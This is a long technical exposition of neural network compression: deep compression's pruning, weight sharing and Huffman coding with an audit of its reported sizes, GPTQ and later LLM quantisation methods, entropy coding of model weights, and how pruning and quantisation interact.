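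| Bits per index, convolutional / fully connected | Shared values per layer | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing (32-bit weights) | – | 42.78% | 19.73% |
| 8 / 5 | 256 / 32 | 42.78% | 19.70% |
| 8 / 4 | 256 / 16 | 42.79% | 19.73% |
| 4 / 2 | 16 / 4 | 44.77% | 22.33% |

The 8/5 setting did not increase the error rate. The 8/4 setting, which suits hardware better, increased it by 0.01 points, or about five of the 50,000 validation images. The 4/2 setting increased it by 1.99 points, or roughly a thousand images. Going by the number of weights that each layer keeps, though, it would shrink the indices from about 4.6 MB at 8/5 to 1.9 MB before any Huffman coding.

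Convolutional layers were again more sensitive than fully connected layers. Accuracy dropped sharply when the convolutional layers used fewer than 4 bits per weight, but for the fully connected layers it did not drop sharply until 2 bits. Other researchers have since measured a network's complexity by the smallest number of shared values it can use without losing much accuracy.

Pruning a network first did not change the number of bits at which quantisation began to reduce its accuracy. Either step alone reduced accuracy once the network was below about 8% of its original size, but together they brought it to 3% without loss. Han and colleagues reason that pruning leaves fewer weights for the same number of centroids to represent, which reduces the error. That holds for the total error, but having fewer weights does not by itself reduce the error per weight. Pruning probably also helps by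 removing the weights near zero, so no centroid has to represent them.

### Two meanings of "dynamic"

Some authors call this step dynamic or adaptive quantisation, because the shared values are fitted to the network and then adjusted by further training. For example, *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses the term "adaptative quantization" in describing work that applies the step inside a random subspace to bound test error.

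In software libraries, "dynamic quantisation" usually means something else. It concerns activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. To store activations between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in $B$ bits, the software divides the range into equal steps, whose size Gholami (2023), in *Quantization Methods for Efficient Inference*, gives as

$$S=\frac{\beta-\alpha}{2^B-1}.$$

Quantising activations between 0 and 5.1 to 8 bits gives steps of 0.02, but the range of activations changes with the input. A static scheme estimates the range once from sample data, then clips a later activation of 6 to 5.1. A dynamic scheme measures the range while the network runs, which takes extra computation. Ranges measured at run time aren't stored in the file, so they don't affect the network's compressed size.

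### Weighting errors by their effect on the loss

Ordinary k-means treats an error of 0.1 the same in every weight, although the loss may be far more sensitive to some weights than to others. The second-derivative scores from pruning suggest a remedy. Moving weight $w_i$ to a shared value $c$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12H_{ii}(w_i-c)^2$, so one can minimise the sum of these terms instead of the plain squared distances. The best shared value for a group is then a weighted average:

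$$c=\frac{\sum_i H_{ii}w_i}{\sum_i H_{ii}}$$

The pruning example had two weights, 0.1 with $H_{ii}=50$ and 0.5 with $H_{ii}=0.4$. If they share a value, ordinary k-means sets it to 0.3, halfway between them, and the estimated loss rises by 1.008. An average weighted by $H_{ii}$ sets it to 0.103, and the loss rises by 0.032. The larger weight loses most of its size, but the network barely depends on it. Like linear placement, weighting by $H_{ii}$ protects the weights that matter, but it uses a measure of their importance instead of inferring it from their size.

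Recent methods for compressing language models use similar weightings. One uses k-means to fit sixteen shared values to each row of a weight matrix, taking into account how large the inputs to each weight tend to be. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Weight Compression for Language Models*, replace the codebook of shared values with two small neural networks. The first converts 16 weights at a time into numbers that the method rounds and stores with arithmetic coding, and the second turns those numbers back into weights. Training minimises the expected number of bits plus the squared error, counting errors more heavily in columns that receive larger inputs.

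They trained this pair on the weights of Llama 3-8B, then used it on other models without retraining. Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0% on four sets of reasoning questions at 16 bits per weight and 69.0% at 3.94 bits. QTIP, a strong method with a hand-designed code, scored 67.7% at 4 bits. Two of the four sets have only 30 questions each, so the difference between the methods is small. Decoding is slower than a table lookup, so the approach best suits storage and transmission. A description length would have to include the size of the decoding network unless the network were part of the code agreed in advance.

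### Evenly spaced grids and their scales

Most quantised language models do not use a codebook fitted by k-means. Yeh, in *Accelerator Architectures for Machine Learning*, gives the reason: a processor has to look up every index and then calculate with the full-precision value it finds, so the method saves storage but no arithmetic. Linear quantisation instead spaces the allowed values evenly and represents a real number $r$ by an integer $q$:

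$$r=S(q-Z)$$

Here $S$ is the step size and $Z$ is the integer that represents zero. When both weights and activations have this form, the processor can multiply and add integers, then apply the step sizes at the end.

Each group of weights shares one step size, because storing a separate one for every weight would save no space. The largest weight in the group sets that step size, which *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) identifies as the main obstacle at 4 bits. Suppose a group holds 0.21, −0.17, 0.30 and 0.70, and the grid runs from −7 to 7. The step is 0.1 and the file stores 2, −2, 3 and 7. If the last weight were 7.0 instead, the step would be 1 and the other three weights would all round to zero. A k-means codebook could give the outlier its own value and use the remaining values for the other weights.

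Smaller groups limit the damage but need more step sizes. In NVFP4, a 4-bit format that recent Nvidia processors support, each group of 16 weights shares an 8-bit scale, which brings storage to 4.5 bits per weight. Its codes stand for 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6 times the scale. The format is in effect a small codebook built into the hardware. Its values are closer together near zero, but the codebook cannot be adapted to a particular layer.

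Another remedy is to rotate the weights before rounding them. A layer computes the same result if one multiplies its inputs by an invertible matrix and its weights by the inverse. A random rotation spreads an outlier over many coordinates. According to Jokar, the rotation cuts the ratio of the largest value to the typical one in a vector of $d$ numbers from order $\sqrt d$ to order $\sqrt{\log d}$. Most competitive 4-bit methods in the research literature now begin with a rotation or a similar transformation.

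### GPTQ: compensating for each rounding error

Post-training quantisation compresses a finished model without full retraining, using at most a small sample of text. Until 2022, the methods that could handle the largest language models rounded each weight to the nearest allowed value, which worked at 8 bits but not at 3 or 4. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that rounds one weight at a time and adjusts the others to compensate. It has the same layer-wise objective as the later SparseGPT, except that the new weights must lie on a fixed grid instead of being sparse.

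With $H=2XX^\top$, where $X$ holds a sample of the layer's inputs, the method rounds weight $w_q$ to its nearest grid value $\mathrm{quant}(w_q)$ and changes the weights in the same row that it has not yet rounded by

$$\delta=-\frac{w_q-\mathrm{quant}(w_q)}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,(H^{-1})_{:,q}$$

where $H$ covers only the weights not yet rounded, including $w_q$. If the only allowed value is zero, this is the update that Hassibi and Stork used for pruning.

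Consider an output that depends on two inputs, with weights 0.4 and 0.3, and a grid of whole numbers. Let both inputs have a mean square of 1 and an average product of 0.8, so that they usually rise and fall together. Rounding to the nearest value turns both weights into 0, and the mean squared error of the output is

$$0.4^2+0.3^2+2(0.8)(0.4)(0.3)=0.44.$$

GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0, but then adds 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to the second, because the second input can partly stand in for the first. The second weight becomes 0.62 and rounds to 1. The errors in the two weights are now 0.4 and −0.7, which partly cancel because they have opposite signs, so the output error is 0.20. The layer's output is closer to the original than before, even though the rounded weights are further from the original weights.

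Deep compression adjusts the shared values without changing which one each weight uses, whereas GPTQ keeps a fixed grid of values and changes which one each weight takes.

An older version of the method chose the best weight to round next separately for every row, which took too long for large models. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order works nearly as well. All rows can then share the same $H^{-1}$, because it depends only on the inputs. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this cuts the work by a factor of about 4,096. Frantar and colleagues also process columns in blocks of 128 to reduce memory traffic. In models with more than a few billion parameters, numerical errors in $H^{-1}$ spoiled at least a few layers. To avoid this, they compute the rows of $H^{-1}$ they need in advance using the Cholesky decomposition, which is more stable.

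GPTQ quantised models with 175 billion parameters in about four hours on one graphics processor. At 3 bits per weight, such a model takes about 66 GB instead of 350 GB and fits on a single 80 GB processor. Text generation was about 3.25 times as fast because there was less data to move. The multiplications were no faster, since the hardware could not multiply 4-bit weights by 16-bit activations directly.

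### Bit widths and losses in 2025 and 2026

GPTQ and its variants are still the standard approach. *G²PTQ* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on seven sets of common-sense questions. The table shows average accuracy in per cent when only the weights are quantised, with one step size for each row of a weight matrix. For G²PTQ, it shows the slower of two versions.

| Model | Method | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
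|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Rounding to nearest | 69.75 | 66.03 | 41.60 | 29.07 |
| | GPTQ | 69.75 | 68.44 | 64.63 | 38.61 |
| | G²PTQ | 69.75 | 69.41 | 66.56 | 51.16 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Rounding to nearest | 49.28 | 41.36 | 29.68 | 28.95 |
| | GPTQ | 49.28 | 41.57 | 33.09 | 29.92 |
| | G²PTQ | 49.28 | 45.80 | 39.83 | 32.93 |

GPTQ lowers the larger model's score by 1.3 points at 4 bits and by 5 points at 3 bits, while plain rounding to 3 bits ruins the model. A score of about 29 is roughly what guessing yields, since Llama 3 8B still reaches it after 2-bit rounding, with a perplexity above one million. The small Qwen model loses nearly 8 points even at 4 bits with GPTQ. The much larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with 125 billion parameters, fell from 78.28% to 77.55%.

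G²PTQ, by Liu and colleagues, improves on GPTQ by matching the output of whole blocks of layers rather than of each weight matrix separately. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) notes that errors from early layers carry over into later ones, so some GPTQ variants weight the errors by the squared slopes of the model's final loss. They usually calculate these weightings once, before any rounding, and the weightings go out of date as quantisation proceeds. G²PTQ recalculates the slopes and second derivatives before each block, and for the last block it matches the model's predictions. Quantising an 8-billion-parameter model takes 2.24 hours with G²PTQ, compared with 0.43 with GPTQ.

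Quantising the activations to 4 bits as well is harder. Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell from 77.77% to 58.08% with GPTQ, but only to 72.94% with G²PTQ. Formats that give each small block of numbers its own scale do better. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) tested them on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and GPTQ kept 95.5% to 99.6% of the original accuracy with weights and activations at 4 or 8 bits.

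Jokar examined the large 4-bit models released in 2025 and 2026 and found that the leading mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, give each group of weights its own scale and keep sensitive parts at higher precision. They do not rotate their weights. Some developers have also returned to training and report using quantisation-aware training, in which the model learns with its weights already rounded. As in deep compression, the network can then adapt to its limited set of values.

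Models that reason step by step before answering tend to write more when their weights have few bits, which offsets part of the gain in speed. Short question sets can miss this effect. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) examines it at 4 bits, which it treats as a practical target, and at a more aggressive 3 bits. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) finds more errors from overthinking in quantised models and proposes a remedy that needs no retraining.

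## Huffman coding and the full count of bits

Pruning and quantisation reduce AlexNet to 8.9 MB. Huffman coding then shrinks the file to 6.9 MB without changing any weight. It involves no training, so Han and colleagues run it once, after the last round of retraining.

### Building the code

David Huffman's 1952 method repeatedly merges the two least likely symbols into a group and adds their probabilities. Suppose A has probability 1/2, B has 1/4, and C and D have 1/8 each.

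1. C and D merge into a group with probability 1/4.
2. That group merges with B into a group with probability 1/2.
3. That group merges with A, which brings the total to 1.

Each merge becomes a fork in a tree, with 0 on one branch and 1 on the other. Reading from the last merge back to each symbol gives 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. This is the same prefix code as before, which averages 1.75 bits per symbol instead of 2. No prefix code that encodes one symbol at a time has a shorter average. Here the average equals the entropy because every probability is a power of 1/2. If the four symbols were equally likely, every codeword would have two bits and Huffman coding would save nothing.

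### Why weights and gaps are uneven

In AlexNet's last fully connected layer, most quantised weights lie near the two peaks on either side of zero. With linear placement, many weights share the values near the peaks and few share those at the extremes. Density-based placement would have started with groups of roughly equal size, so Huffman coding would have saved less.

Even if a layer keeps a share $d$ of its weights at random positions, short gaps between the kept weights are more common than long ones, because a gap of $k$ has probability $d(1-d)^{k-1}$. The last layer of AlexNet keeps 25% of its weights, so a quarter of its gaps should equal 1 and only about 2% should equal 10. By calculation, a Huffman code for such gaps averages 3.2 bits per gap instead of the fixed 4, and Han and colleagues report the same average.

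"Deep Compression" reports that Huffman coding saves 20% to 30% of storage. Its detailed results range more widely, with savings of 16% for LeNet-5, 20% for LeNet-300-100, 22% for AlexNet and 36% for VGG-16. VGG-16 gains most because its convolutional layers hold nearly half of the kept weights. Indices in those layers take 8 bits before Huffman coding and, in most of the layers, fewer than 5 afterwards.

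### When arithmetic coding does better

A Huffman codeword has a whole number of bits, and at least one, which wastes space when one symbol is very common. The first layer of AlexNet keeps 84% of its weights, so about 84% of its gaps equal 1. An ideal code would use a quarter of a bit for each of those gaps, while Huffman coding uses a full bit. If the kept weights are at random positions, the entropy is 0.76 bits per gap and the best Huffman code averages 1.19, in line with the 1.2 that Han and colleagues list. In *Float8@2bits*, Putzky, Genzel and colleagues (2026) give the two conditions under which Huffman coding is inefficient: probabilities that are not powers of 1/2, and an entropy below one bit.

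Arithmetic coding avoids the problem by encoding the whole sequence as a single number. The coder divides the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to the symbols' probabilities, keeps the part that corresponds to the first symbol, divides that part in the same proportions for the second symbol, and so on. The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities of the symbols in the sequence, and any number inside it identifies the sequence. The coder can write such a number in at most $\log_2(1/\text{width}) + 2$ bits, so the overhead is at most two bits for the entire sequence, whereas Huffman coding can waste almost a bit on every symbol.

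Suppose A has probability 0.9 and B has 0.1, and the message is nine As and one B. The width of the message's interval is $0.9^9\times 0.1\approx 0.039$, so arithmetic coding needs about 6 bits, while Huffman coding needs 10, one for each symbol. Giving each pair of symbols its own Huffman codeword lowers the average to 0.65 bits per symbol, which is still well above the entropy of 0.47. The table of codewords grows rapidly as the groups get longer.

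Basic arithmetic coding is slow on graphics processors, because it needs divisions and every step depends on the one before. Recent work mostly uses asymmetric numeral systems (ANS), which Jarek Duda described in 2013. ANS keeps the message in one growing integer $x$. If a symbol has frequency $f$ out of a total of $M$, and the symbols listed before it have total frequency $F$, then adding it changes $x$ to

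$$x'=M\lfloor x/f\rfloor+(x\bmod f)+F.$$

If A has frequency 3 and B has frequency 1, then $M=4$. Starting from $x=10$, adding an A gives 13 and adding a B gives 43. The common symbol multiplies the number by roughly 4/3, which adds about 0.4 bits, and the rare one multiplies it by roughly 4, which adds 2. The decoder divides by 4. A remainder of 0, 1 or 2 means A, and 3 means B. Reversing the formula then restores 10. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rates Huffman coding at 90–95% of the best possible efficiency, arithmetic coding at 98–99% and ANS at over 99%.

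### An audit of AlexNet's largest layer

The layer that Han and colleagues call fc6 has 38 million weights and takes up about half of the compressed file. It keeps 9% of its weights, each with a 5-bit index and a 4-bit gap. That predicts

$$0.09\times\frac{5+4}{32}=2.5\%$$

of the original size, but the printed figure is 3.0%. Filler zeros can account for the difference. With about 0.28 of them per kept weight, the earlier estimate for random positions, the prediction rises to about 3.2%.

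The paper is also inconsistent about how many bits store each gap. Its description of the method gives 5 bits for fully connected layers, but its detailed results give 4. A plot for the last layer shows gaps above 16, which a 4-bit field cannot hold. The averages after Huffman coding provide a second check, with each entry in fc6 taking 3.9 bits for the index and 3.2 for the gap. All rows of this table except the last are calculated from the printed averages.

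| Assumption about fc6 | Before Huffman coding | After Huffman coding |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit gaps, no fillers | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 4-bit gaps, random positions (0.28 fillers per kept weight) | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 4-bit gaps, 0.19 fillers per kept weight | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| 5-bit gaps, random positions (0.05 fillers per kept weight) | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Printed by Han and colleagues | 3.0% | 2.39% |

Gaps of 4 bits, with about 19 fillers for every 100 kept weights, explain both printed figures, while gaps of 5 bits would explain only the first.

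Three other printed averages cannot be right:

- In the last layer of LeNet-5, Huffman coding supposedly lengthens the indices from 5 bits to 5.2. A fixed-length code is itself a prefix code, so the best prefix code cannot be longer on average.
- The average index in LeNet-300-100 supposedly takes 5.1 bits after Huffman coding, although the three layers average 4.4, 4.4 and 4.3.
- The average for LeNet-5 is 4.1 bits, although no layer is below 4.5.

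The LeNet-5 error seems to have carried over into the network's total. The printed sizes of its four layers add up to 2.73% of the original, a 37-fold reduction, but Han and colleagues report 2.55% and 39-fold. The VGG-16 layers add up to 1.9% instead of the reported 2.05%, so the paper understates that network's compression. The AlexNet layers match the reported total to within rounding. These discrepancies hardly matter for making an app smaller, but a guarantee on test error depends on the actual number of bits.

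### What belongs in the count

The file must contain everything that the decoder could not have known before training. It can omit the decoding program if both sides fixed that program in advance. A bias is a constant that a network adds to one of a layer's outputs before applying the simple fixed function. For AlexNet, the parts have roughly the following sizes, again by calculation.

| Part | Size in compressed AlexNet |
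|---|---|
| Indices of shared values, including those of fillers | 3.8 MB |
| Gaps | 3.1 MB |
| Biases, at 32 bits each | 42 KB |
| Codebooks | 5.5 KB |
| Huffman code tables | under 1 KB |
| Layer shapes and field widths | a few dozen bytes |

The code tables are small because the decoder can rebuild a Huffman code from the lengths of its codewords alone. Everything below the first two rows is negligible in a network as large as AlexNet, but not in a small one. For example, LeNet-300-100 has 410 biases, which take 1.6 KB at 32 bits each, or 6% of its 27 KB file.

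Han and colleagues state that their totals include codebooks and positions, but the totals appear to leave out biases and code tables. For example, the last layer of LeNet-300-100 keeps about 260 of its 1,000 weights. Each takes an average of 7.5 bits for its index and gap together, and the layer's codebook has 64 values. The weights and codebook take about 4,000 bits, close to the 4,064 that the printed size corresponds to. The layer's ten biases alone would add 320 bits.

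Settings chosen by trying several values also belong in the count if the decoder needs them. Leaving them out would amount to choosing the code after seeing the network. Recording a choice among $N$ options takes $\log_2 N$ bits. If each of AlexNet's eight layers can have indices of 1 to 8 bits, there are $8^8=2^{24}$ combinations, so recording the choice takes 24 bits. The pruning thresholds add no bits because the decoder never uses them.

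Some recent methods count more carefully. *EntroPack* (Zhang, Duan and Chen, 2026) counts the coded weights, the data that let a processor start decoding at many points at once, the probability tables, the scale of each row and the layout. With a target of 4 bits per weight in an image generator, the stored size was 4.02 bits per weight. With their scales included, the 4-bit formats NF4 and NVFP4 take 4.50 bits per weight, and MXFP4 takes 4.25. For language models, *EntroPack* averages only over the matrices it compresses, which exclude the token embeddings and the output layer, so its bits per weight do not give the size of the whole model. *NeuralZip* (2026) shares Huffman tables between parts of a model and counts each table once. It leaves a block of weights uncoded if coding would save less than 5%, and records that choice too.

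Memory needed only while the model runs is not part of the model's description. Putzky and colleagues compressed LLaMA-2 70B to 18.8 GiB. Running it takes another 0.8 GiB of workspace for decoded weights and about 1.25 GiB for a conversation of 4,096 tokens.

### The entropy of language-model weights

Many developers release language models in BF16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits for the power of two, and seven mantissa bits for the digits. *ZipServ* (2026) reports that the exponents of three well-known models have an entropy of only 2.57 to 2.74 bits. The three most common exponents cover more than 67% of the weights, and the seven most common cover more than 95%. *Unweight* (Nikulin, 2026) describes the sign and mantissa as nearly incompressible. A lossless code can therefore reduce each weight from 16 bits to about 10.6. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) coded the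 exponents and made models about 30% smaller, with outputs identical to the last bit.

We can infer little from this saving about what a model has learned, because an untrained network with normally distributed weights would compress by about as much as a trained one. The weights of a trained network occupy a small part of the range of magnitudes that the exponent field covers. By calculation, random numbers from a normal distribution have an exponent entropy of about 2.5 bits, whatever their spread.

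The older FP16 format has five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. *Huff-LLM* (2025) measured an entropy of 10.54 bits per weight for Llama-3-8B in FP16. Coding whole 16-bit numbers would require an impractically large table, so *Huff-LLM* splits each number into a sign, an exponent and two halves of the mantissa, which raises the total only to 10.61 bits. For the 8-bit FP8 format, Putzky and colleagues reached about 6.5 bits without loss. *To Compress or Not?* (Yang et al., 2026) derives a theoretical limit near 4.67 bits and reports memory savings of up to 26.9% on models with up to 671 billion parameters.

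Tan and colleagues compared several formats on models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Their ANS coder usually came within 0.05 bits of the entropy, and within 0.2 bits for BF16, which needs a larger table because it has more distinct values.

| Format | Nominal bits | Entropy or lossless size, in bits per weight | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | about 10.6 | *ZipServ* |
| BF16 | 16 | 10–12 | Tan and colleagues |
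| FP16 | 16 | 10.5 | *Huff-LLM* |
| FP8 | 8 | about 6.5 | Putzky and colleagues |
| INT8 | 8 | 4–5 | Tan and colleagues |
| INT4 | 4 | 0.6–1.0 | Tan and colleagues |

The INT4 figure conflicts with Schätzle and Püschel (2026), who found in *MINE* that weights in 2-, 3- and 4-bit formats are spread fairly evenly across the available values, which leaves little to save. The disagreement is probably due to the scales. The 4-bit models in *MINE* have a separate scale for every 16 to 128 weights, so each group uses most of the available values. An entropy below one bit means that more than half of the weights share a single value, presumably zero, which can happen when one outlier sets the step size for a whole matrix. For AWQ, a 4-bit format with separate scales for small groups, Tan and colleagues themselves found that the stored size was only 1.1 to 1.3 times the entropy. Their estimate that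 some models could shrink up to tenfold without loss therefore applies to crudely rounded weights, and lossless coding keeps the errors that rounding introduced.

### Quantising with the entropy in mind

Once a coder follows the entropy closely, the number of allowed values no longer determines the size of the file. Putzky and colleagues therefore keep weights in FP8 and adjust only the scale of each output channel, minimising the relative error plus a penalty on the absolute size of the quantised weights. A stronger penalty pushes more weights towards zero and lowers the entropy. At 2 bits per weight, the layers of LLaMA-2 7B still have an average of 35 distinct values, whereas a fixed 2-bit format allows four. Rare large weights can keep accurate values, but they need long codewords.

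On LLaMA-2 70B at 2.1 bits, this method averaged 68.6% on five sets of questions. The original model averaged 72.8%, and GPTQ at 2 bits averaged 34.4%. The method needed no sample text and took less than ten minutes. QuIP# reached 70.9%, but it took about 50 hours on eight processors and needs sample text and, by default, some retraining.

Ryu and colleagues tested the same principle on simulated data and on real weights. Rounding each number separately while controlling the entropy stayed close to the theoretical limit at every size they tried. Methods that use a fixed number of bits fell further behind as the number of bits grew, especially when the data included many extreme values.

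### Where decoding takes place

Han and colleagues used Huffman coding only to store the file. A language model reads nearly all its weights for every token it writes, so weights kept compressed in memory must be decoded each time. The simplest method decodes one block of layers into ordinary graphics memory, multiplies, and then overwrites the decoded weights with those of the next block. *NeuralZip* and Putzky and colleagues both use this method. Writing the decoded weights to memory and reading them back takes extra time, and the models of Putzky and colleagues ran 1.5 to 2 times slower than the uncompressed versions.

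Tan and colleagues instead decode small tiles of a matrix into the processor's fast on-chip memory just before multiplying them. Each tile has its own starting point in the file, so the processor can decode many at once. Their method shrank the weights of a 176-billion-parameter Mixtral model from 262 GB to 164 GB. On four graphics processors, the freed memory let the system handle 95 requests at a time instead of 20, and total output rose from 241 to 391 tokens per second. Individual users waited longer, because the median time per token rose from 110 to 170 milliseconds. Cloudflare's *Unweight* also decodes in on-chip memory and made a model 22% smaller. *Huff-LLM* proposes building Huffman decoders into the processor.

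Decoding the weights adds relatively little time when the model processes many tokens at once. Zhang and colleagues compressed Qwen3.8-27B to about 4 bits per weight. The compressed model took 14.98 seconds to read a prompt of 32,768 tokens, compared with 14.87 seconds for the uncompressed model, but it took 236 milliseconds to produce eight tokens, compared with 116.

Jokar lists the return of variable-length coding to inference as an open problem. Schätzle and Püschel report progress on the hardest case, a single user who receives one token at a time. They combine decoding and multiplication in one step and tune the code to each graphics card. With the 2.1-bit method of Putzky and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B ran 2.52 times as fast as the best alternative on one consumer card and 1.48 times as fast on a more powerful one. The fastest setting stored the same weights, with the same entropy, at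 2.24 bits per weight on the first card and 3.43 on the second, where reducing computation mattered more than reducing memory traffic. Someone measuring complexity by file size would therefore choose the smallest setting, however slow it is to decode.

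## Checking what the compressed network has lost

Han and colleagues tested deep compression on four networks, and the error rate did not rise in any of them.

| Network | Size | Reduction | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 1,070 KB → 27 KB | 40-fold | 1.64% → 1.58% | – |
| LeNet-5 | 1,720 KB → 44 KB | 39-fold | 0.80% → 0.74% | – |
| AlexNet | 240 MB → 6.9 MB | 35-fold | 42.78% → 42.78% | 19.73% → 19.70% |
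| VGG-16 | 552 MB → 11.3 MB | 49-fold | 31.50% → 31.17% | 11.32% → 10.91% |

The small improvements mean little. On MNIST, 0.06 points is six of the 10,000 test digits. VGG-16 gained 0.33 points, or 165 of the 50,000 validation images, but the compressed network also had training that the original did not get. Han and colleagues give one result for each network, so we can't tell how much the errors would vary from run to run.

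### What each step adds

| AlexNet after | Size | Reduction | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 240 MB | – | 42.78% | 19.73% |
| Pruning | 27 MB | 9-fold | 42.77% | 19.67% |
| Pruning and quantisation | 8.9 MB | 27-fold | 42.78% | 19.70% |
| All three steps | 6.9 MB | 35-fold | 42.78% | 19.70% |

The 27 MB for the pruned network leaves out the positions of the weights. Storing each position as a 4-bit gap from the previous weight would bring the size to at least 30 MB, an 8-fold reduction from the original network. The sizes in the last two rows include the positions.

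Pruning keeps one weight in nine, and quantisation cuts each of those from 32 bits to an average of 5.4. If the positions of the kept weights took no space, the two steps would shrink the network 54-fold. Storing each position as a 4-bit gap lowers that to 31-fold, and filler zeros account for most of the further drop to 27-fold.

Pruning and quantisation together can shrink the network to 3% of its original size without losing accuracy, while either one alone loses accuracy below about 8%. To reach 8% alone, quantisation has to use 2.6 bits per weight, and pruning has to keep at most 8% of the weights. Together they keep 11% of the weights at 5.4 bits each, so neither has to go that far.

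Earlier methods did much worse on the same network. Factorising the weight matrices made AlexNet 5 times smaller but raised its top-1 error to 44.02%. Another method made it 3.7 times smaller, with an error of 42.90%.

### Networks with less to remove

AlexNet and VGG-16 were unusually easy to compress because most of their weights are in fully connected layers. In AlexNet, these layers hold about 59 of the 61 million weights. The reductions below are calculated from the sizes Han and colleagues report for each layer.

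| Network | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2.3 million weights, 11-fold | 59 million weights, 38-fold |
| VGG-16 | 14 million weights, 14-fold | 124 million weights, 80-fold |

Later image networks mostly dropped the large fully connected layers. In *SQuantizer*, Park, Xu and Brick (2018) tried pruning and 4-bit quantisation on ResNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2015. They report that ResNet-18 shrank 18-fold and its accuracy fell from 70.4% to 69.4%, while ResNet-50 shrank 17-fold and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 75.5%. MobileNet-v2, which has only 3.6 million weights, shrank 9- to 13-fold and lost nearly two percentage points of accuracy.

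Even these compression factors are too high, because they don't count the bits needed to store the positions of the remaining weights. ResNet-18 kept 43% of its weights. With 4 bits for each of these and a bitmask that uses 1 bit per original weight, it would need 0.43 × 4 + 1 = 2.7 bits per original weight, which is a 12-fold reduction. Quantisation to 4 bits without any pruning gives an 8-fold reduction and slightly better accuracy, 69.7%.

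Convolutional networks can shrink much further if some loss is acceptable. In *Joint Pruning & Quantization for Extremely Sparse Neural Networks*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out that deep compression's gains came mainly from fully connected layers. They compressed a purely convolutional network that estimates depth from a pair of images, removing 98% of its 5.2 million weights and rounding the rest to powers of two. The file shrank from 18.5 MB to 0.2 MB, and accuracy fell from 99.10% to 97.14%. Yu and colleagues call this a 2% sacrifice, but the share of wrong pixels tripled, from 0.90% to 2.86%.

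### Whether pruning and quantisation interfere

Han and colleagues say their main insight is that pruning and quantisation can compress a network "without interfering" with each other. As evidence, they report that AlexNet's accuracy began to drop at the same number of bits whether or not they had pruned it first.

Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Interplay Between Sparsity and Quantization*, call two methods orthogonal if combining them, in either order, never causes more error than the sum of the errors each causes alone. They proved that pruning and quantisation are not orthogonal in general. Their proofs cover magnitude pruning and number formats in which the largest value in a block sets the step size.

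A block of four weights is enough to show both of their main results. The weights are 0.70, 0.14, 0.06 and 0, the grid has steps of 0.1, and pruning must remove two of the four. All four inputs are 1, so the output is the sum of the weights.

| Treatment | Weights | Total change in the weights | Output | Error in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, 0.14, 0.06, 0 | – | 0.90 | – |
| Rounding only | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0 |
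| Pruning only | 0.70, 0.14, 0, 0 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Pruning, then rounding | 0.7, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Rounding, then pruning | 0.7, 0, 0.1, 0 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The separate changes in the weights add up to 0.14. Pruning first stays below this, and Harma and colleagues prove that it always does. Pruning never removes the largest weight in a block, so the step size stays the same and the kept weights round as they would have anyway. Rounding first can exceed the sum. Here it makes 0.14 and 0.06 equal, and pruning then happens to remove the one that used to be larger. With a largest possible rounding error of $\delta$, blocks of $M$ weights of which $N$ survive, and $n$ weights in all, the excess is at most

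$$2\,\delta\,\frac{M-N}{M}\,n,$$

which is 0.2 for the example. The actual excess is 0.04.

Rounding alone, however, causes no error in the output, because the errors in the second and third weights cancel. Pruning alone causes an error of 0.06. Together they cause an error of 0.10, even in the better order, because pruning removes one of the two rounding errors that cancelled. If the inputs are rounded too, the output error gains another term, the product of the inputs' rounding errors and the pruned weights, though this is usually smaller.

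The proofs show that extra error can occur, but its size has to be measured by experiment. Harma and colleagues add the separate increases in perplexity to the original model's perplexity and compare the sum with the combined model's perplexity. Qin's figures for Llama-3.1-8B, which include a version retrained for 2:4 sparsity on 13 billion tokens, allow the same comparison. The expected values in the last three rows are calculated from Qin's figures.

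| Model and compression | Original | Quantised only | Pruned only | Expected if losses add | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, 2:4 sparsity, 6-bit (Harma and colleagues) | 5.12 | 5.24 | 9.30 | 9.42 | 10.68 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, 2:4 sparsity, 8-bit integers (same) | 5.12 | 5.19 | 9.30 | 9.37 | 9.37 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, 50% sparsity, 8-bit integers (same) | 5.12 | 5.19 | 6.31 | 6.38 | 6.94 |
| OPT-6.7B, 2:4 sparsity, 8-bit floating point (same) | 10.86 | 11.25 | 15.48 | 15.87 | 15.70 |
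| Llama-3.1-8B, retrained 2:4, 8-bit floating point (Qin) | 6.31 | 6.36 | 8.13 | 8.18 | 8.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, retrained 2:4, NVFP4 (Qin) | 6.31 | 6.98 | 8.13 | 8.80 | 8.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, retrained 2:4, 4-bit integer weights (Qin) | 6.31 | 6.90 | 8.13 | 8.72 | 8.45 |

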